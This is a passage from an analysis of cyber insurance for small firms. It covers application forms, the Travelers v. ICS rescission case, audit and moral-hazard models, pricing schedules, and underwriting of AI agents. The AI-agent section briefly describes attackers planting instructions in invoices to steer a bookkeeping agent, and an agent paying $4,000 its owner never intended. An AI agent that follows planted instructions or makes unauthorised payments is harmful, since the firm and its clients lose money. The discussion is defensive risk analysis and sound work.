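There is very little evidence that filling in an application form improves a firm's security. Two studies, by Woods and colleagues and by Adriko and Nurse, compared the text of forms with the text of standards, but neither followed the firms that filled in the forms. Owners can certainly learn from the questions. An owner who has never heard of multi-factor authentication (MFA) may look it up, and a lawyer advising on applications would tell her to check before answering. But if every answer is easy to give,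 she may also conclude that the insurer only wants a ticked box.

A few forms offer help as well as asking questions. Adriko and Nurse found an Australian form that offered applicants free anti-malware software if they agreed to install it within 30 days. On a British broker's form, firms that had not tested their network for weaknesses could request a remote audit by a specialist. This help could plausibly make a difference at a firm with no security staff, but Adriko and Nurse do not measure how many applicants accepted it.

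The closest survey evidence comes from Kaseya, which sells software to companies that run other firms' IT. It surveyed 1,132 people at such companies and in internal IT teams. *The Control Cyber Insurers Expect Is The One IT Teams Find Hardest* (Hinton, 2026) reports that rules from regulators or insurers prompted clients' security spending as often as attacks did. This finding doesn't separate insurers' rules from regulators', and it concerns requirements more than application questions. It also measures spending as IT suppliers see it, not whether security improved.

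An insurer could run a much better test by giving half its applicants a short form and the other half a form with several exact questions about payments, then checking both groups' settings three months later.

### Travelers v. International Control Services

A false answer may go unnoticed for years, until the firm makes a claim. The best-known dispute of this kind in cyber insurance concerns International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. ICS was a medium-sized business, with 150 employees according to Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*. But when Travelers asked on its form who was responsible for network security, ICS named its chief executive and president, much as a small firm would.

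*Cyber Insurance, Rescission, and Damages Exposure* (Dedman, 2023) sets out the allegations. In March 2022, ICS's president signed a statement about MFA, separate from the main application. He answered that ICS required MFA for email, all remote access, and administrators' access to servers and other systems. The statement defined MFA and listed these as minimum controls for getting a policy. On the main application, ICS again answered yes for administrators but "N/A" for remote access. An underwriter who compared the two documents had reason to ask ICS about the difference.

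The policy began on 4 April, with a premium of $22,193 and cover up to $1 million. On 25 May ransomware hit the company. Travelers investigated and said that ICS had been using MFA to protect only its firewall. In July Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, which means cancelling it as if it had never existed. Travelers said it would not have issued the policy had it known, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022).

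On 26 August, Travelers and ICS jointly asked the court to rescind the policy, and it did so four days later without a trial. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that ICS would have no cover for past, present or future claims, that Travelers could not bring the same case again, and that each side would pay its own costs.

The outcome settled the matter for ICS, but no judge decided whether the answers were false, whether the president knew, or whether protecting the firewall could count as a partial yes. The case sets no precedent on these points. Dedman argues that its practical effect on other policyholders may matter as much as a ruling. The case did show that an insurer may act on a wrong answer about a single control.

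Whether a firm can lose its cover over an innocent mistake is a separate legal question. In an earlier dispute involving the hospital operator Cottage Health, the insurer argued that a careless misstatement was enough to void cover, even without intent to deceive. Inside Privacy's *Cyber insurer seeks to void data breach coverage because of purported misstatements* warns of "post-loss underwriting", in which an insurer waits for a claim before searching the application for errors, which may be innocent and unrelated to the loss.

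These disputes depend largely on whether the misstatement was material, meaning important enough to affect the insurer's decision. Two recent cases on other kinds of insurance had different results. In September 2025 a federal court in Illinois allowed an insurer to rescind a telecommunications company's policy because its renewal application had left out a tax audit (Insurance Law Alert, *Insurer Entitled To Rescission Of Policy Based On Material Misrepresentations*, 2025). In a New York case against a contractor, Travelers failed to establish materiality before trial, and the judge left the question for trial (Mealey's, *Judge*, 2026). A ten-person firm with a $40,000 loss could hardly afford to litigate the question that far.

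### When an insurer will check a claim

Panda and colleagues use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, to work out when firms misreport and when insurers check. In their model, each firm knows whether it has a certain control, but the insurer doesn't. If a firm reports having the control, the insurer gives it a discount without first verifying the report. If the firm later makes a claim, the insurer can either pay it or audit first. An audit costs money, but if it reveals a false report, the insurer pays nothing on the claim.

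Firms that have the control always report it. A firm without it compares a certain gain, the discount *d*, with the risk of losing a payout *l*. It loses the payout only if it has a loss, with probability *β*, and the insurer audits, with probability *θ*. The insurer compares the audit cost *a* with the payout it would save if the report turned out to be false. Let *φ* be the share of firms that really have the control. The equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, takes one of two forms when an audit costs less than the payout and the discount is smaller than the loss:

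- If *φ* is above (*l* − *a*)/*l*, the insurer never audits, and every firm claims the discount.
- If *φ* is lower, the insurer audits some claims and some of the firms without the control misreport. For firms that care only about average gains and losses, the insurer audits a share *θ* = *d*/(*βl*) of the claims from firms that took the discount. A share *δ* = *φa*/((1 − *φ*)(*l* − *a*)) of the firms without the control report that they have it.

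Suppose that 60 of 100 bookkeeping firms require a person to approve each payment, and that an insurer gives a $300 discount to any firm that says it does this. Each firm has a 2% chance per year of a loss that would lead to a $35,000 payout. The insurer can audit a claim for $5,000 and refuse to pay if the firm lied. If it audits 43% of claims from firms with the discount, a firm that lies can expect to lose about $300 a year in refused payouts, which cancels out the discount. Ten of the 40 firms without the control lie, so one in seven firms with the discount is lying. Auditing seven claims costs $35,000 and, on average, saves one $35,000 payout, so the insurer does equally well whether it audits or pays without checking.

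The formula for *δ* corrects the one that Panda and colleagues print, *a*/((1 − *φ*)*l*), which would give 36% instead of 25%. Their derivation includes the cost of auditing firms that claimed no discount, although the insurer never audits those firms in their equilibrium. In the model, the control also makes a loss less likely, which the corrected formula leaves out. Including this effect would put the share of false reports among actual claims somewhat above one in seven.

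In this model, if more than 86 of the 100 bookkeepers had the control, too few could be lying for audits to be worth their cost, so all the others could misreport without risk. More expensive audits increase misreporting, whereas a bigger discount leads the insurer to audit more often. Small claims are the hardest to police, since no insurer would spend $5,000 on an audit to avoid paying a $4,000 claim.

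Panda and colleagues modelled a larger business, an information company with $40 million in revenue, a premium of $3,630 and a typical loss of $170,000. They assumed that an audit costs between $5,000 and $100,000. At $5,000, the insurer stops auditing only when it believes that over 97% of firms have the control, but at $100,000 it stops at 41%. In their simulations, an insurer that audited according to the model earned more than one that never audited. Yet in 2019 they knew of only one cyber claim that an insurer had refused because the firm lacked the security it had reported. They concluded that most insurers probably never audited, though there may have been private refusals.

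The model assumes that each firm knows whether its answers are true, which fits small firms badly. A bookkeeper who sincerely believes that MFA protects every account isn't lying to get the discount, so the threat of an audit doesn't change her behaviour. She learns of her mistake only when the insurer refuses her claim. The model also treats each firm's controls as fixed before the firm applies for insurance, so it can show when audits discourage false answers, but not whether they lead firms to add controls.

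### Questions about AI agents

Insurers are now writing questions about AI agents, and many of the same problems arise. Cowbell will assess three factors for its new policy: observability (monitoring), autonomy (the tools' authority) and governance (controls). Bacudo names these factors but gives no questions or weights. Trout and colleagues propose a much longer list for underwriters, which is the source of most of the questions in the table. The table groups the questions under Cowbell's three factors and gives the bookkeeping firm's answers.

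| Question | The firm's answer | Could the owner know? |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy** | | |
| Does the agent recommend actions or carry them out? | It pays bills after staff approve them, and drafts tax returns that a bookkeeper files | Yes |
| Could it pay a bill without approval? | The settings suggest not, but nobody has tried | Only by testing it |
| What can it read and change? | Email, ledgers and the bank connection | Yes, if someone checks the permissions |
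| Is it one agent or several working together? | It looks like one | Only from the vendor |
| **Observability** | | |
| Does the firm keep a log of what it does? | The office manager thinks so | Yes, by opening the log |
| How often do staff overrule it? | Nobody has counted | Only if the software records it |
| **Governance** | | |
| Who is responsible for its risks? | The office manager | Yes |
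| Did anyone test it before use? | Informally, for an afternoon | Yes |
| Is there a plan for stopping it after an incident? | Nothing in writing | Yes |
| What happens when the model changes? | The vendor may switch models without asking | Only from the vendor |
| Does it filter out malicious instructions in invoices? | The sales page says it does | Only from the vendor, if the vendor has tested it |

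The owner can answer about half of these questions from memory or after a few minutes of checking. Some of those answers would be useful to an insurer and might prompt her to act. If she discovers that nobody has a plan for stopping the agent, she can write down who disconnects it from the bank. But she cannot honestly answer yes or no about the vendor's filters. If the form has no "don't know" option, she may repeat the vendor's claim as her own, and the insurer may hold her to it after a loss.

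Trout and colleagues would also ask whether the person in charge understands safeguards such as the "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three abilities: handling material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. An attacker who plants instructions in an invoice needs the agent to have all three to steal data or money. The bookkeeping firm's agent reads suppliers' invoices, sees clients' ledgers and sends payments, so it appears to break the rule. Staff approval removes the third ability for payments only if the software prevents the agent from paying without it. The agent might also be able to send email without approval, which a question about payments alone would not reveal.

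A firm can truthfully say that it limits what its AI agent may do and still lose money through the agent. Hinton (2026), in *An AI Agent Can Pass Every Check And Still Make A Payment*, gives an example from Shufti, a company that sells software for verifying agents. An agent authorized to manage payments up to $5,000 sends $4,000 that the account owner never meant to pay. An insurer that asked only whether the firm had a payment limit would record this firm as protected.

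An insurer learns more from the question about overruling the agent than from asking whether a human is involved. If staff approved all 600 of last month's payments, the agent may be very accurate, or staff may be approving payments without reading them. The insurer can follow up on either possibility.

Self-assessment looks no more reliable for AI agents than for MFA. The security company RSA paid for a survey of 2,551 security and technology leaders, all at organisations with at least 2,500 employees. Hinton (2026) reports in *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* that 49% of those who were extremely confident they could find every agent had had an incident involving one, compared with 17% of the least confident. RSA suggests that companies may have become more confident because they invested after an incident, or that they may be more confident than their control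 over agents justifies. Confident companies may also be better at noticing incidents. The percentages don't apply to a small firm with one agent, which has no trouble finding it, but an underwriter who treated confidence as a sign of safety would have been wrong about the companies surveyed.

RSA's chief executive advises underwriters to ask for evidence instead of ratings. RSA sells identity security and may profit from this advice, but the advice is sound and need not be expensive for a small firm to follow. The bookkeeper could send a screenshot of the agent's permissions, an extract from its log, and the result of a test in which it tried to pay an unapproved bill. The test might take ten minutes, and the owner would learn whether the agent can make such payments, which she needs to know whether or not she buys the policy. When only the vendor can answer a question, the insurer could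 ask the vendor once and use the reply for every customer with the same product.

Those replies would still go out of date. Trout and colleagues criticise questionnaires as slow, rigid and a snapshot taken once a year. If the bookkeeper answers accurately in January and the vendor changes the model in March, her answers may no longer describe the agent by the time it makes a mistake.

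## Moral hazard and premium discounts

An insurer that knows what controls a firm has can base the premium on them. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* (Majuca, Yurcik and Kesan, 2006) argued that this was making the internet safer, because firms would spend more on protection to lower their premiums. But insurance also weakens a firm's reason to take care, since the insurer pays for most of a loss. A discount makes the firm safer than it would be without insurance only if it more than offsets this effect.

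### What a control is worth to an insured firm

Let *x* stand for the amount of care a firm takes. Care costs *c*(*x*) a year and lowers *p*(*x*), the yearly chance of a loss of size *L*. An uninsured firm that looks only at average costs chooses the *x* that minimises

*c*(*x*) + *p*(*x*)*L*.

An insured firm pays the deductible *D* instead of the whole loss, but it also pays a premium *P*(*x*), which may depend on its care. It minimises

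*c*(*x*) + *p*(*x*)*D* + *P*(*x*).

At the best level of care, a little more care costs exactly as much as it saves. If a prime marks the rate of change as care increases, so that *p*′ is negative, the firm stops adding care at these points:

- Uninsured: *c*′ = −*p*′*L*
- Insured at a flat premium: *c*′ = −*p*′*D*
- Insured at a premium that depends on care: *c*′ = −*p*′*D* − *P*′

Because *D* is smaller than *L*, the firm with a flat premium stops adding care sooner than the uninsured firm. The third line matches the first when *P*′ = *p*′(*L* − *D*). The insurer pays *L* − *D* after a loss, so the premium has to fall by as much as extra care reduces the insurer's expected claims. This pricing restores the firm's full incentive to take care. Majuca and colleagues take this idea from 1970s economics research, which showed that insurance could even increase care if the insurer observed that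 care and priced it into the premium.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose the hypothetical bookkeeping firm's AI agent has a 2% chance each year of losing $100,000 by paying a fraudster. The firm could cut that chance to 1% by having a second person check every payment to a new bank account, which would take 20 hours a year at $35 an hour, or $700. Its policy costs $3,000 a year and has a $10,000 deductible.

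| The firm's situation | What it pays after a loss | Yearly saving from the control | Does it buy the $700 control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured | $100,000 | $1,000 | Yes |
| Insured, flat premium | $10,000 | $100 | No |
| Insured, flat premium, $70,000 deductible | $70,000 | $700 | Breaks even |
| Insured, $600 discount for the control | $10,000 | $700 | Breaks even |

The control costs $700 and prevents $1,000 of expected losses. With a flat premium, $900 of that benefit goes to the insurer and only $100 to the firm, so the firm has no financial reason to buy the control. The insurer then has to charge a premium that covers the 2% risk, and the firm pays through that premium for losses the control would have prevented.

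A deductible would also restore the incentive, but it would have to be $70,000. That would leave only $30,000 of cover, which few owners would pay much for.

At these figures, moral hazard affects the firm's decision about a control that halves the risk only if the control costs between $100 and $1,000. The firm would buy a less expensive one with or without insurance, and would not buy a more expensive one in either case. Several controls on an AI agent cost very little. Removing its permission to delete the ledger takes a few minutes, and setting a spending cap may take less. If a small firm lacks these controls, the owner has probably not thought of them, so asking about them on an insurance form may do more good than offering a discount.

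A real policy also leaves the firm with costs beyond the deductible, such as lost clients and the owner's time. Pain and Romanosky put payouts at nearly 70% of the cost of an incident for small and medium-sized firms. If the bookkeeping firm had to bear the other 30%, the control would save it $300 a year, still well short of $700. Without a discount, the firm would buy the control only if lost clients cost it $60,000 on top of the deductible.

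### How large a discount the insurer can afford

The discount has to be at least $600 for the firm to break even. The insurer saves $900 in expected claims, so it can afford a discount of up to $900. If it gives $600, it keeps $300 for checking that the control exists and for profit.

If a control removes a share *s* of expected claims and the insurer expects a loss ratio of *r*, the largest discount that pays for itself is *s* × *r* of the premium. For example, an insurer that expects $1,800 in claims on a $3,000 premium has a loss ratio of 60%, so if a control halves those claims, the discount can be at most 30%. At that loss ratio, a 25% discount would pay for itself only if the control prevented at least 42% of expected claims. Few single controls are likely to do that across everything a policy covers.

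Checking that a firm has the control can easily use up the remaining $300. Majuca and colleagues report that two early security assessments cost about $20,000 and $25,000, several times the whole premium in this example. Insurers soon began replacing some of that work with online questionnaires. But an insurer that gives the discount without checking pays $600 to any firm that says it has the control, so firms again have a reason to answer falsely.

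How far a discount can restore care therefore depends on what the insurer can observe. *Cyber Insurance for Cyber Resilience* (Liu and Zhu, 2023) compares insurance contracts under different monitoring rules and treats moral hazard as a matter of degree. An insurer could confirm from a screenshot that an AI agent's software requires a second person to approve payments to new accounts, but it could not see whether that person reads the invoice. Once the firm has its discount, it can save most of the 20 hours by clicking "approve" without looking, and its premium will stay the same. Discounts should work better for controls that need no further effort, such as removing one of the agent's permissions, than for those that need someone's attention every week.

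An insurer can learn which firms are safer, without inspecting them, by letting them choose their deductible. Majuca and colleagues describe the standard theory, in which safer firms choose less cover at a lower price. Suppose the insurer offers the bookkeepers $600 off for accepting a $50,000 deductible. A firm that already checks its payments has a 1% risk, so the extra $40,000 in deductible costs it $400 a year on average, and it takes the offer. A firm without the check has a 2% risk and would lose $800, so it keeps the old policy. The insurer can now tell the two kinds of firm apart, but the offer doesn't persuade the second firm to start checking, because even with a $50,000 deductible the check would save it only $500 and cost $700.

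These calculations assume that the firm considers only averages. Most owners would give up some money to avoid a large loss, which is why they buy insurance. That preference also makes a $50,000 deductible less attractive than it would be if only averages mattered.

### Firms that could not pay for the loss

The comparison so far has assumed that an uninsured firm pays for all the harm it causes, but many small firms could not afford to. Suppose the bookkeeping firm is a limited company with $50,000 in assets, and the $100,000 that its agent sends to a fraudster belongs to clients. The clients can recover at most $50,000 from the firm and bear the rest of the loss themselves.

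For this firm, the control saves 1% of $50,000, or $500 a year, so the firm doesn't buy it even without insurance. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, because it can't lose more than its assets in a court judgment. An uninsured firm whose assets *A* are smaller than the loss minimises *c*(*x*) + *p*(*x*)*A*, so it takes too little care. In this example, any firm with less than $70,000 to lose would skip the control.

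This firm would never have bought the control uninsured, so insurance can't make it drop the control. With a discount slightly above $600, the firm would take more care insured than uninsured, and its clients would have an insurer able to pay them. This is a better argument for insuring very small firms than the usual claim that insurers make them as careful as they would be uninsured.

But such a firm has little reason to buy the policy. Going uninsured costs it an average of $1,000 a year, while the premium alone is $3,000. A client could change that by requiring cover in the contract. The owner may also have more to lose than the company's assets. If closing the business would cost her another $20,000 in future income, her total potential loss reaches $70,000, enough to make the control worth its price.

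### How insurers have set prices

American insurers that sell in the regulated, or admitted, market must file their pricing rules with the states, and the public can read them. State law requires that prices be neither excessive nor inadequate, and that differences between customers reflect real differences in risk. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019), in *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, collected 235 filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017. They found 69 distinct price schedules:

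| How the insurer set the price | Schedules |
|---|---|
| One price for every firm | 15 |
| One price for each broad hazard group | 4 |
| A base rate, adjusted for features such as industry and past claims | 11 |
| The same, with a further adjustment for answers about security | 39 |

Of the 69 insurers' schedules, 39 (57%) linked price to security in some way. Woods cites the research as showing that most insurers did not price on security, but the published count doesn't support this.

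The smallest firms were the least likely to benefit from that link. *The State of Cybersecurity and Opportunities for Cyber Insurance*, a presentation by Romanosky (2022), explained that insurers aimed flat rates at small businesses. In its example, the insurer put the chance of a computer attack at 0.20% a year and its cost at $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. The insurer then set the premium at $153, so that 35% of it would remain after the expected loss. Cover for liability from the firm's network cost another $227. Every customer paid the same, whatever its industry or controls.

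This is the flat premium that the theory describes, and it is too low for a discount to be useful. The two covers together cost $380 a year, so even giving them free to careful firms would not pay for a $700 control. A low premium usually means that the insurer expects small or rare losses, in which case expensive controls are worth less. But the firm may lose much more than the policy covers, and the premium doesn't reflect that uninsured loss.

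For larger policies, the insurer multiplied a base rate by a series of factors. Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021), in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, studied 26 Californian schedules and published part of one. For $1 million of cover with a $10,000 deductible, the base rate was $1,914 for a firm with revenue up to $10 million and $5,225 for a firm with revenue between $50 million and $100 million. The industry factor ranged from 0.804 for the safest group to 1.905 for the riskiest, so two small firms with the same revenue could pay $1,539 and $3,646.

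A small firm is unlikely to choose a deductible high enough to make it careful. In the same schedule, raising the deductible from $10,000 to $100,000 multiplied the price by 0.82, a saving of $345. If the bookkeeping firm has a 2% chance each year of a $100,000 loss, the extra $90,000 it would have to bear costs it an average of $1,800 a year. It would therefore keep the low deductible and have only a weak incentive to be careful.

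Revenue affected premiums most across the market. Woods found that some insurers charged the largest companies 100 times as much as the smallest. Insurers disagreed about which industries were risky. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, a slide presentation by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, includes a schedule that put accounting firms in the cheapest group, at 0.85 times the base rate, and healthcare in the most expensive, at 1.20 times. Revenue and industry may predict losses well, but pricing based on them gives a firm no reason to be careful, because a bookkeeper cannot change industry to save money and does not want to shrink.

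Much of this pricing was guesswork. In 56 of the filings that Romanosky and colleagues read, the insurer explained to the regulator how it set its prices. Many said they had too little data on cyber losses. One set its deductibles at "what we believe to be an appropriate level". Others copied their competitors, which the industry regards as normal practice. One insurer used ten years of claims against people who manage other people's money to estimate how losses would grow, because it had no closer data. An insurer that guesses the base rate is probably also guessing the discount for a control.

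### The size of discounts, then and now

The bookkeeping firm would buy the control only if that control alone earned a 20% discount. Woods describes one insurer's discount schedule, which contained ten questions, each worth about 5% of the price. A firm got the full 25% discount only if it satisfied all ten. On a $3,000 premium, 5% is $150. Adding the $100 that the firm saves on its deductible makes the control worth $250 a year, which is still too little for the firm to buy it. For this reason, Woods doubts that discounts gave firms much incentive to invest.

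The British underwriters he interviewed judged a firm's security as a whole and could not put a value on any single control. One said "it wouldn't be like 10% discount for if you take good logs". Another said that many technical controls did not necessarily affect the price, though an underwriter might consider them when deciding whether to offer cover.

Some discounts were large enough but rewarded the wrong thing. Romanosky and colleagues reproduce a Californian insurer's price adjustment for liability cover, which depended on whether the firm had a written security policy and whether it reviewed that policy at least once a year. The insurer multiplied the price by 0.80 to 0.90 if both answers were yes and by 1.10 to 1.20 if both were no, with the underwriter choosing the exact figure. On a $3,000 base, the gap between the middle of the two ranges is $900. A small firm could save that much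 by downloading a template policy and scheduling an annual review, without changing how it pays its bills.

The usual figure for the largest discount has hardly changed since. Trout and colleagues write that cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25% to firms with excellent security, including MFA, good backups and software that detects attacks on the firm's computers. A firm would need several controls to earn the full discount. Even if the bookkeeper got all 25% for one control, the discount on a $1,914 premium would be $479. With the $100 saved on the deductible, the total savings would still be $121 less than the control's cost.

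Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to vary prices at least as much as cyber insurers do. They point to nuclear insurers, who have long varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. A ten-person bookkeeping firm's premium, unlike a nuclear plant's, is too small to cover an engineer's visit, so the comparison is more useful for companies that build AI agents than for those that rent them.

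Recent figures on what small firms alone pay are scarce. Across the American cyber insurance market, total premiums fell by 7% in 2024 while the number of policies barely changed, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). The average premium therefore fell by about 7%, though some of the fall may come from customers buying less cover. On a $3,000 premium, 7% is $210, more than the $150 discount that the insurer in Woods' example gave for one satisfactory answer. In a market like this, a firm can save more by asking its broker for another quote than by adding a control.

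Prices for AI cover will be harder to study. Cowbell's policy for small firms' AI agents will be non-admitted, so no state filing will show how much an approval step lowers the premium.

### Why a clean record earns almost nothing

An insurer could avoid inspecting controls by using experience rating, which bases each firm's premium on its own claims. Careless firms should have more losses, so they would come to pay more. This works reasonably well for customers with many claims, but small firms have too few.

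Actuaries decide how far to trust a customer's record by giving it a weight, called its credibility. Under a classical standard, a record earns full weight when the number of claims has a 90% chance of falling within 5% of its expected value. If claims occur independently and *n* is the expected number, the actual number typically varies by about √*n*. A range that holds 90% of outcomes extends 1.645 times as far, so full weight requires 1.645√*n* to be no more than 0.05*n*. This gives *n* = 1,082 claims. A smaller record gets the weight

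*Z* = √(*n*/1,082),

and the insurer bases the rest of the price on similar firms.

With a 2% chance of a claim each year, the bookkeeping firm can expect 0.1 claims over five years, so its weight is √(0.1/1,082), or about 1%. A delivery company that expects 50 van accidents a year would have a weight of 48% over the same period.

If the bookkeeping firm goes five years without a claim, the insurer lowers its estimate of the yearly risk from 2% to 1.98%, and a premium that moves in proportion falls by $29. If the firm has one claim in those five years, the premium rises by about $260. The difference is $288 a year, or roughly $1,440 over the five years that the claim stays on the record. Since the control makes a claim one percentage point less likely, experience rating adds about $14 a year to its value, far less than the additional $600 the firm needed.

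Insurers have the same problem when they price whole groups of firms. At a 2% claim rate, an insurer would need a year's records from about 54,000 bookkeepers to reach 1,082 claims. One insurer in the filings that Romanosky and colleagues studied told its regulator that it could not use claim counts to judge credibility because it had received no claims in three years.

The standard of 1,082 claims also covers only the number of claims, and their size varies enormously. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) studied three large databases of cyber incidents and found that extreme losses were so common that, in most cases, the mean and variance were statistically infinite. This means the average never settles, because sooner or later a new loss is large enough to shift it. The data lean towards large, publicly reported incidents, and the limit on a small firm's policy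 caps the insurer's loss. Still, an insurer needs more than 1,082 claims to estimate their average cost as well as their number.

Underwriters do not have to follow the formula. Many price schedules include a factor for past claims, and an underwriter may treat a recent loss as a sign of bad habits and raise the price sharply or refuse to renew. Fear of these penalties could make an owner more careful than $14 a year would. But it could also lead her to keep quiet about small losses. Careful firms would sometimes be penalized for bad luck too, since a firm that checks its payments still has half the risk of one that doesn't.

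### A proposed price for AI agents

AI agents have an even shorter record of claims than computer networks had. Trout and colleagues argue that waiting for one would not help much, because agents change so quickly that old claims would soon stop predicting new ones. In July 2026 they proposed a pricing formula that relies more on tests of the agent itself:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

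Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of one per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. Together they give the expected loss. The insurer then adjusts this for the system's setup, the industry, and accumulation risk. The division at the end adds the insurer's margin, as when the flat-rate insurer turned $99.60 into $153.

Trout and colleagues call the formula schematic and give no values for it. The table uses invented values for the bookkeeping firm, whose agent makes 600 payments a month.

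| Input | Illustrative value | What the firm could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | $90,000 after the deductible | The largest payment the agent can make and the balances it can reach |
| Probability | 1 in 360,000 payments | Very little, apart from known past errors |
| Exposure | 7,200 payments a year | An exact count, from the log or bank statements |
| System | 1.0 | Its approval rules and permissions, but not the vendor's filters |
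| Sector | 1.2 | Its line of work |
| Accumulation | 1.1 | The names of the vendor and, perhaps, the model |
| Profit margin | 20% | Nothing, since the insurer sets it |

The expected loss is $1,800 and the premium is $2,970. The firm can supply some of the inputs easily and accurately, but the most important one, the probability, would have to come from the vendor or an independent tester. Measuring it is difficult enough to need separate treatment.

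For an ordinary premium, an insurer usually estimates exposure from revenue, which is a poor measure of how much a firm relies on its agent. The bookkeeper could double the number of payments the agent makes, and so roughly double the risk, without raising the premium until renewal. Charging by use would make the owner consider whether each new task is worth its risk. Trout and colleagues add that light users would no longer subsidise heavy ones, which could make cover affordable for firms that use an agent only occasionally.

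Counting an agent's actions can lead to a wrong estimate of risk, though. If the agent misreads a tax rule and repeats the mistake in forty returns, a single failure has caused all forty errors. Multiplying a failure rate by forty would misjudge both the likelihood and size of the loss.

A small firm would get its discount through the system factor. If the insurer set it at 0.8 for a firm that checks payments to new accounts, the premium would fall by $594, almost exactly the amount the bookkeeper needs. But the insurer would have to avoid counting the control twice. If it tested the agent with the payment check switched on and found that the probability had halved, the premium would fall to $1,485 before any discount. Applying the factor of 0.8 as well would lower it to $1,188 for the same control.

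Halving the premium would give the firm far more than the $600 it needs. The discount would also exceed the $900 that the insurer saves in claims before any loading, because the formula scales everything, including the insurer's margin, with the expected loss. A 20% margin would drop from $594 to $297. The insurer would gain from the firm's improved safety only if the lower price attracted enough extra customers.

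The formula also has no separate term for the cost of finding all this out. A few thousand dollars of testing is small compared with a large company's premium, but it could exceed the bookkeeper's. Testing a popular bookkeeping agent once for all the firms that rent it would spread that cost.

Shared tests could also make discounts useful for features that a small firm doesn't control. Some defences against prompt injection keep an agent's instructions strictly separate from the material it reads, while others only try to spot suspicious text. Trout and colleagues want insurers to distinguish between them. The bookkeeper can't install the stronger kind herself, but if her broker told her that insurance would cost $400 less with a rival agent that has it, she could consider that when deciding whether to renew her subscription.

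## Controls required as a condition of cover

A $150 discount will not persuade the bookkeeping firm to spend $700 a year checking its agent's payments. An insurer is more likely to succeed by refusing to sell the policy without the check, because the firm would then lose all its cover. The refusal works only if the firm wants the policy and can't buy a similar one elsewhere on easier terms. Cyber insurers began refusing firms on these grounds on a large scale around 2020, after years in which competition had made it very hard to do so.

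### Why lax insurers won customers

Some of the first cyber insurers were strict. Woods and Wolff's *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* describes a broker called InsureTrust whose auditors tested clients' networks and then told clients how to rebuild them. One insurer estimated in 2000 that the best companies spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar helping customers avoid losses. But the business was very profitable. AIG reportedly had a loss ratio of 11% on its early policies, and profits like that attracted competitors, who could win customers by asking for less.

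In *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, Woods writes that applicants and brokers looked for the underwriters with the lowest standards and prices, which kept better-informed insurers from using what they knew. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021) reports much the same, based on 53 interviews held between July 2020 and January 2021, most of them with people in insurance. The study came from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, and the University of Kent, with funding from the National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency. Competitors undercut underwriters who insisted on conditions, and a reinsurer complained that brokers wanted "the broadest possible terms at the cheapest possible price". Competition was especially intense for small and medium-sized customers, whose application might contain as few as four questions. Insurers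 also felt unable to refuse a claim or a renewal even when the customer had been negligent.

Low losses made this behaviour reasonable for a while. Suppose a control costs a bookkeeper $700 a year and halves the claims on a $3,000 policy. At a loss ratio of 25%, the insurer expects $750 in claims, so the control saves it $375. Even if the insurer passed on the whole saving, the bookkeeper would do better with a competitor that didn't require the control. At a loss ratio of 73%, the control saves the insurer $1,095, so the insurer could cut the premium by more than $700 and still keep some of the saving. Large American cyber insurers had roughly these loss ratios in 2018 and 2021, respectively.

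### The ransomware losses

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a firm's files until the firm pays the attacker. Until about 2018, most cyber claims followed thefts of customer data, which mainly affected large companies. Ransomware could stop a business of any size from trading, and insurers had to pay for the lost income as well as the repairs.

American insurers must file figures on their cyber policies every year, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. The table uses the filings that Woods and Wolff collected for 2018 to 2022. The later premiums come from Business Insurance's *Cyber insurance premiums fall in U.S. for first time, up globally* and Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026). The last two loss ratios are from AM Best,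 which rates insurers' finances, as reported by Reinsurance News.

| Year | Cyber premiums of US-based insurers | Change on the year before | Median loss ratio of large insurers | Loss ratio of the whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2.0 billion | | 25% | |
| 2019 | $2.2 billion | +12% | 33% | |
| 2020 | $2.7 billion | +22% | 57% | |
| 2021 | $4.8 billion | +76% | 73% | |
| 2022 | about $7 billion | about +45% | 51% | |
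| 2023 | $7.25 billion | about +4% | | |
| 2024 | $7.1 billion | −2% | | 48.7% |
| 2025 | $7.5 billion | +6% | | 53.0% |

The premiums up to 2022 are estimated from individual insurers' premiums and market shares. The medians cover about 14 insurers a year. Woods and Wolff's text gives 23.4% for 2018 and 76.9% for 2021, which doesn't quite match their table. The growth in 2025 came mostly from one insurer moving business to the United States from abroad.

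Higher prices account for much of the growth in 2021 and 2022, though new customers also contributed. Higher prices alone would eventually have restored profits, but insurers also wanted fewer claims, and the hard market let them insist on controls.

The fullest account of those conditions is Mott, Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place*, from a second project by RUSI, Kent and two other universities, which the National Cyber Security Centre also funded. They interviewed 65 people and held a workshop in February 2022 that brought in 31 more. Underwriters could recite the list of required controls from memory. It usually included:

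- MFA, either on every account or at least on accounts that people use from outside the office
- endpoint detection, which is software that watches a firm's computers for signs of an attack and can block it
- backups kept offline, where an attacker who has broken into the network can't reach them.

Many insurers also wanted prompt software updates, limits on remote access and a network divided into separate parts. Because there was little systematic data, they based the list on their own claims and on advice from the specialists who clean up after attacks. Woods and Wolff quote one insurer as saying its new ransomware model came "from my understanding and not from real data".

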